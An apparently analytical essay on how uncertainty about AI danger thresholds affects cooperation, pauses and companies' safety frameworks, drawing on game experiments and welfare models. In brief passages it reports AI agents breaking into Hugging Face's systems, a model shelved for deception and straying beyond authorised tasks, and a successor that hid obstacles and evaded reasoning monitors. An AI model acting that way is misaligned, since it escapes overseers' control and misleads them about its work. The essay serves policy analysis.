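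Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* estimates that uncertainty must shrink to within about 10 percent of the true threshold before cooperation improves. That figure is specific to the game it studied. In the Magdeburg experiment, every group failed when the threshold range was 135 to 165, which is also within 10 percent of the average. Groups there still cooperated when the range was about 3 percent either side of the average, but not when it was 7 percent. How precise a warning has to be depends on how much is lost through restraint and through failure, so no single percentage will apply to AI.

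Wide uncertainty did less damage in the Australian game than in Magdeburg, partly because the range started at $0, so even a group that contributed little had some chance of success. But groups that faced this uncertainty also contributed 85 percent as much as those who knew the threshold, compared with about half in Magdeburg. Playing ten rounds probably helped, because people could see whether the others were keeping their promises.

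A warning might also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, using an online game with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and the groups first believed they needed between 50 and 150 tokens in total. Halfway through, some groups learned they would need 135 to 165, and others 145 to 155.

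Contributions rose sharply, but only 28 percent of the first set of groups and 36 percent of the second reached 150 tokens, compared with 28 percent of groups that had expected a threshold between 100 and 200 from the beginning. The warned groups therefore had no statistically significant advantage. When contributions rose, there was little time left to catch up. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by the halfway point needed to contribute 90 of the 100 that the rules still allowed.

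Some groups failed even when they knew the threshold. Every group that knew it needed exactly 100 tokens paid them, but only 64 percent of groups succeeded when the known threshold was 150, which required three quarters of everyone's money. Even if AI developers knew where the danger threshold was, they might therefore fail to hold back if they had to give up too much. They also can't count on a precise warning, because capability tests reveal so little about where the threshold lies.

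### What carries over to AI?

An AI developer that gives up some capability is doing the equivalent of buying a chip. The profit it forgoes replaces the €0.95, and its share of the catastrophe replaces the €15. Both are vastly larger than in the laboratory, but the dividing line depends only on their ratio. A developer who expects the catastrophe to kill everyone, and sees only ordinary profits in the next model, might hold back even if the threshold is quite uncertain. If a developer instead expects the winner to dominate the world and thinks most disasters would be survivable, it would need to know the threshold quite precisely before it held back.

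A handful of AI companies has an advantage over nearly two hundred countries in cooperating mainly because members of a small group can talk, watch each other and respond. The group's size alone gives no advantage, because the number of players doesn't appear in the formula for the dividing line.

Monitoring is harder in AI than in these games, where the players eventually saw exactly what everyone had contributed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, notes that developers can train models covertly, and that people may not agree on which capabilities are dangerous until someone has developed them. Better surveillance would help with the first problem but not the second. If two companies agreed to stay below the danger threshold, each could see everything the other did and still not know whether the other had broken the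 agreement. They would do better to agree on something they could observe, such as the amount of computation used in training.

AI also differs from the climate games, in which contributions add up and a generous player can make up for a stingy one. The most capable AI system determines the danger, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so nobody can compensate for a developer that goes too far. If each developer stops at its own best guess of where the threshold is, the most optimistic guess determines everyone's risk, as in the unilateralist's curse.

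Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They may all mean it, but their support is weak evidence of what they will do. The Magdeburg students mostly kept their promises when they knew roughly where the threshold was, but mostly broke them when the range of possible thresholds was widest, and the companies' situation looks more like the second case.

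Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that people need to create their own penalties when fear of the threshold doesn't deter them, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer. The penalty can be much smaller than the loss from the catastrophe. In the widest version of the Magdeburg game, the last chip cost its buyer €0.95 and reduced the buyer's expected loss by €0.15. A fine of just over €0.80 for each missing chip would have turned the game back into a coordination game. The players would still have had to agree how many chips each of them owed, but they wouldn't have needed to know the threshold to do so.

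### Stopping at a level known to be safe

Rivals might also agree to stay where they are. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) models people who share a freshwater reservoir that seawater will ruin if they draw the water down past a certain point. They don't know where that point is, but they know their present use is safe. If they use more and nothing happens, they learn the new level is safe too, but not how close they have come to disaster.

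If the present supply is valuable enough, each user prefers to leave it alone as long as the others do, so they can cooperate without knowing the threshold. If it isn't, they may take a single step, usually larger than would be best for the group, and stay at the new level if they survive. Diekert concludes that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds doesn't hold once people play over time.

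For AI, this would mean treating today's best models as the limit. The more useful those models already are, the more developers would lose in a catastrophe, and the less reason they have to gamble. This argument for a pause doesn't require anyone to locate the threshold. But capability is harder to hold steady than a water level, because customers can add to a model's abilities after its release and rivals may keep stronger models secret. Experience with an earlier version also doesn't prove that an improved one is safe.

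### If the threshold may not exist

The players in the climate games knew there was a threshold, whereas some people in AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that any level of capability is decisive. By Barrett and Dannenberg's arithmetic, this doubt should make cooperation harder. If the Magdeburg students had thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the threshold existed, their average loss from ignoring it would have fallen to €7.50. The dividing line would then have been about 7.9 chips, so even the 10-chip range from 145 to 155 would have been too wide for cooperation.

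Fishing experiments had more hopeful results. In *Uncertainty can help protect local commons in the face of climate change*, Schill and Rocha (2019) worked with 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared an imaginary stock of up to 50 fish and could talk to each other. Some groups learned that a change in the climate had made the fish reproduce much more slowly whenever the stock fell below 28. Others learned that this might happen, with a probability of either 50 percent or somewhere between 10 and 90 percent.

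The groups with the vaguest information typically kept 31 fish in the water, compared with 29 for groups that were certain of the threshold and 27 for groups with no threshold. None of the 16 vaguely informed groups used up the stock, but 5 of the 16 groups without a threshold did. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, and differences between the communities could outweigh the effect. Schill and Rocha suggest that players who saw the stock shrink could blame the climate instead of each other, so they kept trusting their group.

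*Collective action and the risk of ecosystem regime shifts* (Schill, Lindahl and Crépin, 2015), an earlier laboratory experiment, varied the chance that a threshold existed from 10 to 100 percent. Groups were no more likely to overuse the resource when the chance was low. But they were more inclined to agree on a plan at the start when the threshold was certain or very likely, and groups that agreed early were more likely to avoid collapse.

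The fishers didn't know whether the threshold existed, but they knew exactly where it would be if it did, so they could agree to keep 28 fish in the water as a precaution. A developer who is unsure whether AI has a danger threshold has no such number to propose. Still, a vague threshold seems to be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

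### When uncertainty favours a pause

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, uncertainty makes states more willing to pause, because cutting corners does less to help them win. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible, but their equations include only doubt about who will win.

This is consistent with the climate experiments, where players were uncertain about the threshold rather than about who would win. Players who don't know where the threshold is find restraint less attractive, because each is less sure that its own restraint will prevent a catastrophe. Uncertainty about who will win makes racing less attractive instead, since each player is less sure of winning by racing.

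Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built has a different effect. In the model, one of the two states always succeeds in building it. If there were instead an even chance that neither could, the prize and the catastrophe would both become half as likely, and the choice between racing and pausing would stay the same. Such doubt would favour a pause only if racing had costs of its own, such as the price of the data centres. A government could therefore be reluctant to spend a trillion dollars on a superintelligence that might be impossible, and just as reluctant to give up a profitable next model because of a danger whose threshold nobody knows.

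## How much risk is the next step worth when the threshold is unknown?

Governments and developers weigh the next step largely by what it would do for them. Someone who cared equally about everyone would have to estimate the benefit of taking the step now, the chance that it crosses the danger threshold, the loss if it does, and how much waiting would lower that chance. Waiting is better if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

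Suppose the next step has a 1 in 15 chance of crossing the threshold, as in the sealed-envelope example after five safe steps, and crossing it would kill all 8 billion people. Taking the step then causes about 533 million expected deaths. Waiting might also lead to deaths, since about 60 million people die each year and advanced AI might save some of them. But even if AI would end all of those deaths at once, a delay of up to about nine years (533 ÷ 60) would be worthwhile if it removed the risk, counting only people now alive.

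| Assumptions | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Waiting removes the whole risk, and AI would end all deaths | 9 years |
| Waiting removes only half the risk | 4.4 years |
| AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths | 36 years |
| Waiting removes half the risk, and AI would prevent a quarter of deaths | 18 years |
| As in the first row, but one future generation of 8 billion also counts | 18 years |

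The longer figures are rough, because the number of deaths per year changes as populations age. They also count every death as an equal loss. Most people who die each year are old, and AI might give each of them only ten more years. The catastrophe would take about 50 years from the average person, the 40 they can expect now plus the extra ten. On those assumptions, the nine-year limit becomes 44 years.

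Each year, 0.75 percent of the world's population dies. So even if AI would end death, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research would halve the risk, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1.5 percent. Someone who doesn't know where the threshold lies can therefore still decide, because waiting is worthwhile whether the next step carries a 3 percent or a 15 percent risk.

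Not knowing the risk can also be a reason to wait. Suppose the next step is equally likely to carry no risk or a risk of 2 in 15. The average risk is still 1 in 15, so the expected toll of going ahead today is still 533 million deaths. But if a year's research could show which it was, a developer could go ahead only if the step was safe. The year's delay would lead to at most 60 million deaths.

Counting all future generations makes almost any delay look worthwhile. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. Removing a one-in-a-million risk would then save 10 billion expected lives and justify a delay of about 167 years, even if AI could end all deaths today. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, but the case for waiting doesn't depend on doing so if the risk is 1 in 15.

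### What is extra wealth worth?

People hope AI will make them richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that. He first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He admits he made up the risk figure.

The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption at a 1 percent risk of death, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. Once it reaches ten, they should stop because another year of AI is no longer worth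 the risk.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should keep going for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. At an annual risk of 2 percent, the stopping ratio drops to five, and they should never start because the ratio is already six.

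Jones then considers a one-time risk that people take in return for permanently faster growth. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and "longer life" means that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of extra consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
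|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same for every doubling (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Falls quickly (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Falls very quickly (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the second row, a risk of 1 in 15, or 6.7 percent, is too high to accept for 10 percent growth and only just acceptable for infinite consumption. Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than higher consumption does, because people are then weighing one chance of dying against another.

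Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, it lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also doubles lifespans, it raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because everyone born later would live longer too. This second result depends on the model's assumption that people who turn AI down never get another chance. If they could wait, later generations might have the long lives without the gamble. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower.

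These cutoffs also apply to everything AI might bring, and a single new model would deliver only part of it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept for advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against accepting that much risk for each new model, because the total risk people are willing to run has to cover the whole series. At 2 percent per model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

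### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die without it and 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is now or never, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff falls to 33 percent.

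Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The delay that maximises the remaining lifespan of people now alive is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With a 50 percent risk today that falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If the same risk falls by only 10 percent a year, it is 9.4 years. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress shortens it because waiting achieves so little.

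I think the formula is sound, but the death rate Bostrom puts into it is too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. For a delay of a few years, the actual current death rate matters, and it is about 0.75 percent a year. The table applies both rates to a starting risk of 1 in 15.

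| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.75% death rate | Risk left after the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1 year | 6.0% |
| 50% | 1 year | 2.8 years | 1.0% |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months | 0.3% |

The correction lengthens the delays, but they are still not very long. In the top row, the options are almost equally good. That row also shows how much risk a calculation like this can justify. If safety research is slow, someone who cares only about the lifespans of people now alive should launch after a year, even with a 6 percent chance of killing all of them.

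Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system with the abilities of artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow after a few months or years, when the easy discoveries run out. He therefore advises reaching that capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In his view, the length of the pause should depend on safety tests, which he assumes would separate terrible systems from passable ones but could rarely tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

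An unknown threshold is a problem for this plan. Building a system quickly and then pausing before deployment makes sense only if building and studying it is much safer than deploying it. If the danger begins during training or internal use, the pause comes too late. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test environment.

Bostrom leaves the question of future generations to later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer infuriating, since Bostrom chose which question to answer first and policymakers may take the answer literally. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and wouldn't answer 95 percent or even 1 percent.

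### What does a month of waiting buy?

Delay reduces the danger only if people use the time to make the models safer, and nobody has measured how much safety a month of research produces. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk of running an existing model for another month from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. A developer that merely slows down still takes all the same steps and runs each model for longer, so total risk could rise.

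Gan's scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project's forecasters. A developer going at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly everything, and has a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control. The related *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this chance to 40 percent. If loss of control killed everyone, the pause would save 2.8 billion expected lives and lose at most 60 million. But the drop to 40 percent is an input to the model, based on judgement, so it isn't evidence that pauses work.

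Gan also estimates what customers would lose if a developer put safety first. Suppose safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months if it used all of the developer's computing power. The developer could work only on safety for 7.5 months and then follow its original development path. Its computing power would have grown by then, so that path would take a smaller share of its chips and leave more for safety. Over five years, customers would lose about 4 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received. If safety research were less productive, they would lose 13 percent under a longer version of the plan, and an 8 percent chance of catastrophe would remain. The loss is small for such a large reduction in danger, if safety research is anywhere near as productive as the forecasters suppose.

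In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, asking whether a 1-in-15 risk is acceptable leaves out much of the decision, because a developer that could have made it 1 in 100 has no good reason to accept 1 in 15.

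### Whose risk is it to take?

A gamble can be good for people on average without anyone having the right to take it for them. Häggström points out that the taxi driver who wants to jump the opening drawbridge at least asks the passengers first. He says Sam Altman has asked very few, perhaps none, of the 8 billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

In medicine, patients can refuse a treatment after hearing the risks. Häggström acknowledges that this rule is hard to apply to projects that affect everyone. Almost no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, but without one, some people have to live with a risk they refused. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom's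 paper contains "not a word about consent".

This objection exposes a weakness in the surgery analogy. A surgeon normally needs only one patient's consent, but an AI launch would affect billions of people who want different things. Bostrom himself notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, healthy and comfortable ones. Income also matters in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and an annual extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American should refuse 10 percent growth, while someone living on half as much should accept it for a time. Neither we nor developers can therefore assume we know what an informed public would choose.

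The fact that the developer would die too removes one kind of unfairness, because the developer isn't gambling only with other people's lives. It is also some evidence that the developer sincerely thinks the risk is worth taking. But sincerity doesn't give anyone authority over other people, who can still refuse the risk, just as taxi passengers can refuse a risk that their driver would share.

Developers share the danger, but they also stand to gain far more than most of the people at risk. Self-interest can even make them less careful. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Humanity can wait 50 years for a safer system, but someone with 20 years to live can't.

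Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same question to slowing down, where a developer that chooses a careful pace still chooses it for everyone. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

### The costs of caution

Nobody asks the people who will die during a delay for their consent either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. Like many people, I think imposing a new danger is worse than leaving people exposed to an old one, but 60 million deaths a year still matter. That difference could justify requiring more than a slight expected gain before taking the risk.

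A delay can also let a less careful developer take the next step first. Suppose a developer could halve its 1-in-15 risk by pausing, but a careless rival had a 50 percent chance of overtaking it and would then take the same step at a risk of 1 in 10. The overall risk would still be 1 in 15, and people would have died of other causes during the pause. The AI Futures Project estimates, in a figure Gan uses, that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A nine-year delay may be worth the lives lost during it, but no developer or country could achieve it alone.

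Bostrom lists many other ways for a pause to go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving throughout, so that capability jumps when the pause ends. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban. He sees fewer of these problems when a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends once a rival catches up, though this also means it may last only a few months.

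The precautionary principle says that people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious or irreversible harm, which is sensible advice when the threshold is unknown. In its strictest form, though, it requires anyone who wants to do something dangerous to prove first that it is safe. Häggström comes close to this when he says that developers should convincingly demonstrate, before release, that the risk is small. He also argues that today's safety tests can't demonstrate this. If he is right, no developer can meet his standard yet, and the rule amounts to a ban. Taken literally, the strict principle would also forbid the ban, since nobody can prove that going without better AI is safe.

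A regulator could ask the easier question of how much another six months of safety work would lower the risk. The answer would still be a judgement, but a developer with unfinished experiments and known faults would have trouble claiming that the reduction would be zero.

Another possibility is to limit how fast AI advances. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that knows less than a firm about a new technology and suspects the firm wants to go too fast. People discover some of the technology's dangers only by scaling it up, and others only as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can give society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately learns, by capping how far the technology can advance in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. Because the firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less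 from failure, any reason it has to go slower than the cap would make society want to go slower too.

A cap like this doesn't require proof of safety, and people can still stop later if new evidence is worrying. But the regulator must be able to measure how far the technology has advanced, and the cap it sets depends on its beliefs about the danger. A regulator that thought the next step carried a 1 percent risk would allow much faster progress than one that thought it carried 15 percent.

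## How do AI companies' own rules deal with an unknown threshold?

For now, AI companies mostly set their own limits, which they publish in frontier safety frameworks. These policies tie precautions to particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic introduced its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

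A company first names an ability that would be dangerous, then tests its models for it. One example in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. If a model reaches the trigger level, the company puts specified safeguards in place, such as programs that block dangerous answers and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

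Under such a plan, a company doesn't have to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, but it still has to set the trigger at the right level and notice when a model reaches it.

### A trigger set too high, or a test that misses

If the trigger level lies above the danger threshold, a company can follow its rules perfectly and still cause a catastrophe. Companies set these levels by judgement and sometimes revise them. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, didn't call for those safeguards. Reaching those levels would now prompt only further tests and faster preparation, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company may well have been right, but it had no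 way to check the change against the danger threshold.

Anthropic's trigger for research acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace, has the same weakness, because nobody has shown that a smaller speedup is safe. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier triggers.

The Hugging Face break-in is a small-scale example of AI causing harm below a capability level that triggers a company's rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI did not yet suspect that any of its models had reached Critical, its highest level for hacking ability.

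A framework can also fail because the tests miss an ability, especially one that grows quickly between tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on hacking contests rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In 2024, Anthropic had changed its schedule for testing improved models from every three months to every six, because the shorter schedule took up too much of its teams' time. It would test sooner only if training grew substantially. An increase like the one OpenAI reported could happen between two tests six months apart.

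### Acting on doubt

A company can guard against dangerous abilities that its tests miss by reversing the burden of proof and requiring safeguards unless it can rule those abilities out. Suppose it thinks a new model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, and its tests would detect that ability 80 percent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent. A company that waits for proof of the ability would then release the model without extra safeguards, while one that must rule it out would add them unless it considered 8 percent close enough to zero.

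This rule makes sense when safeguards cost much less than the harm they prevent. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a model that had the ability, they are worth paying for whenever the chance that the model has it is above 1 percent.

Anthropic acted on this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not yet determined whether the model was far enough below the company's trigger level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. All its earlier models had been released under the weaker ASL-2. The new safeguards included programs that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of dangerous answers, along with more than 100 security controls. One of these limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because a model's weights are very large files,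 the limit would make stealing them slow and give staff a better chance of noticing.

Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed the model didn't need them. Nine months later it was still improving them, and the evidence on biological weapons was still ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick capability tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished, so a company that required proof of danger before adding safeguards would still have been waiting for it.

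But Anthropic designed these safeguards to stop people from misusing or stealing a model. They would do much less to restrain a model with the wrong goals of its own.

OpenAI reached a similar point with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from preliminary tests and expert assessments. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

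Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. If monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covered. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all training runs in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework.

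OpenAI made these real sacrifices without proof that Astra was Critical, but they were brief. The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. Even if safety research halved the danger every 2.9 months, the optimistic figure in Gan's scenario, two weeks of it would reduce the danger by only about 10 percent. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as Axios reported.

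The "cannot rule out" rule has a more basic limit. It helps when a test may have missed an ability, but not when the company has set the trigger level too high. The company could correctly rule out the ability it had named and still have a model above the danger threshold.

The rule also becomes less useful for telling models apart as they improve. OpenAI already plans as though every new model could reach the High level for hacking. Once a company can't rule out danger in any new model, safety depends on whether its safeguards are good enough, and adequate safeguards for the highest capability levels may not exist yet.

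### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI explains. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a model had crossed an important threshold. Second, governments had been slow to act, and those in the United States now put competitiveness and growth first. Third, a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards required at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the world's most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

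The third reason is a good argument against promising to build such safeguards alone, but not against promising to stop without them. The old promise mattered most when a company couldn't make its next model safe, and Anthropic withdrew it because that case was becoming plausible. To its credit, the company said so openly. It considered keeping the promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but rejected that option.

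Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that has reached the research-acceleration trigger and the public version leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other companies are already creating, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

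Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only when it is clearly ahead or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections. If it had three close rivals, two careful and one careless, neither condition would be met, so neither promise would require a delay. The policy no longer contains a promise to pause in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when such a promise would be hardest to keep.

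Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, including if other developers made no similar commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded such commitments were worthless. Anthropic's policy page lists four more versions between then and July 8. Frequent revision makes sense when the evidence keeps changing, but it also means the rules only weakly restrain the company that writes them.

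### A trigger met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic had to apply the trigger level for research acceleration. On November 2 it told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. On November 10 it said that it had met the trigger level, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing and explains that the policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling.

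The filing was about where Anthropic's research was heading and did not mean that a particular model had met the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met it, though it was uncertain.

Acting on a forecast is sensible here because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will always act late. It was also more cautious than waiting for agreement on whether Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed it in July, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking it had not.

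The policy calls for ambitious security research, thorough alignment assessments and records of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. But it doesn't require Anthropic to slow down, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

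This trigger is also harder to act on than the one for biological weapons. Anthropic loses few customers by blocking advice on making weapons. But Mowshowitz reads its October filing to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. On that reading, the company is trying to achieve what its own policy treats as a warning.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

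OpenAI went further in September, this time because of alignment. On September 28, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

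This is the clearest case so far of a company holding back a major model because of how it behaved. But OpenAI kept developing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and released it about seven weeks later, in mid-November.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. The model's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's standards stopped a model whose faults its tests could find, but they are less reassuring about a model that shows more signs of recognising tests.

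### The critics and the companies' answer

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on Anthropic's reputation as the company prepared to sell shares. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signatories include Nobel and Turing Award winners and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos". Nate Soares, who wants to halt the race to superintelligence, also signed. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead, and their statement proposes no specific rule.

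Anthropic did weaken its pledges, replacing a promise to pause with goals and conditional promises. The charge that it did so "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which the company explained publicly on the day it took effect. The charge fits the November threshold decision better, because Zinner found no announcement of it on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

AI companies have spent money and accepted delays of weeks to deal with dangers they could identify and knew how to reduce. No frontier developer has yet stopped for as long as it might take to solve a problem it doesn't know how to solve. Anthropic once promised to do so, but withdrew the promise before having to act on it.

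The companies argue that the risk would not fall if only one of them stopped. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have expressed similar concerns.

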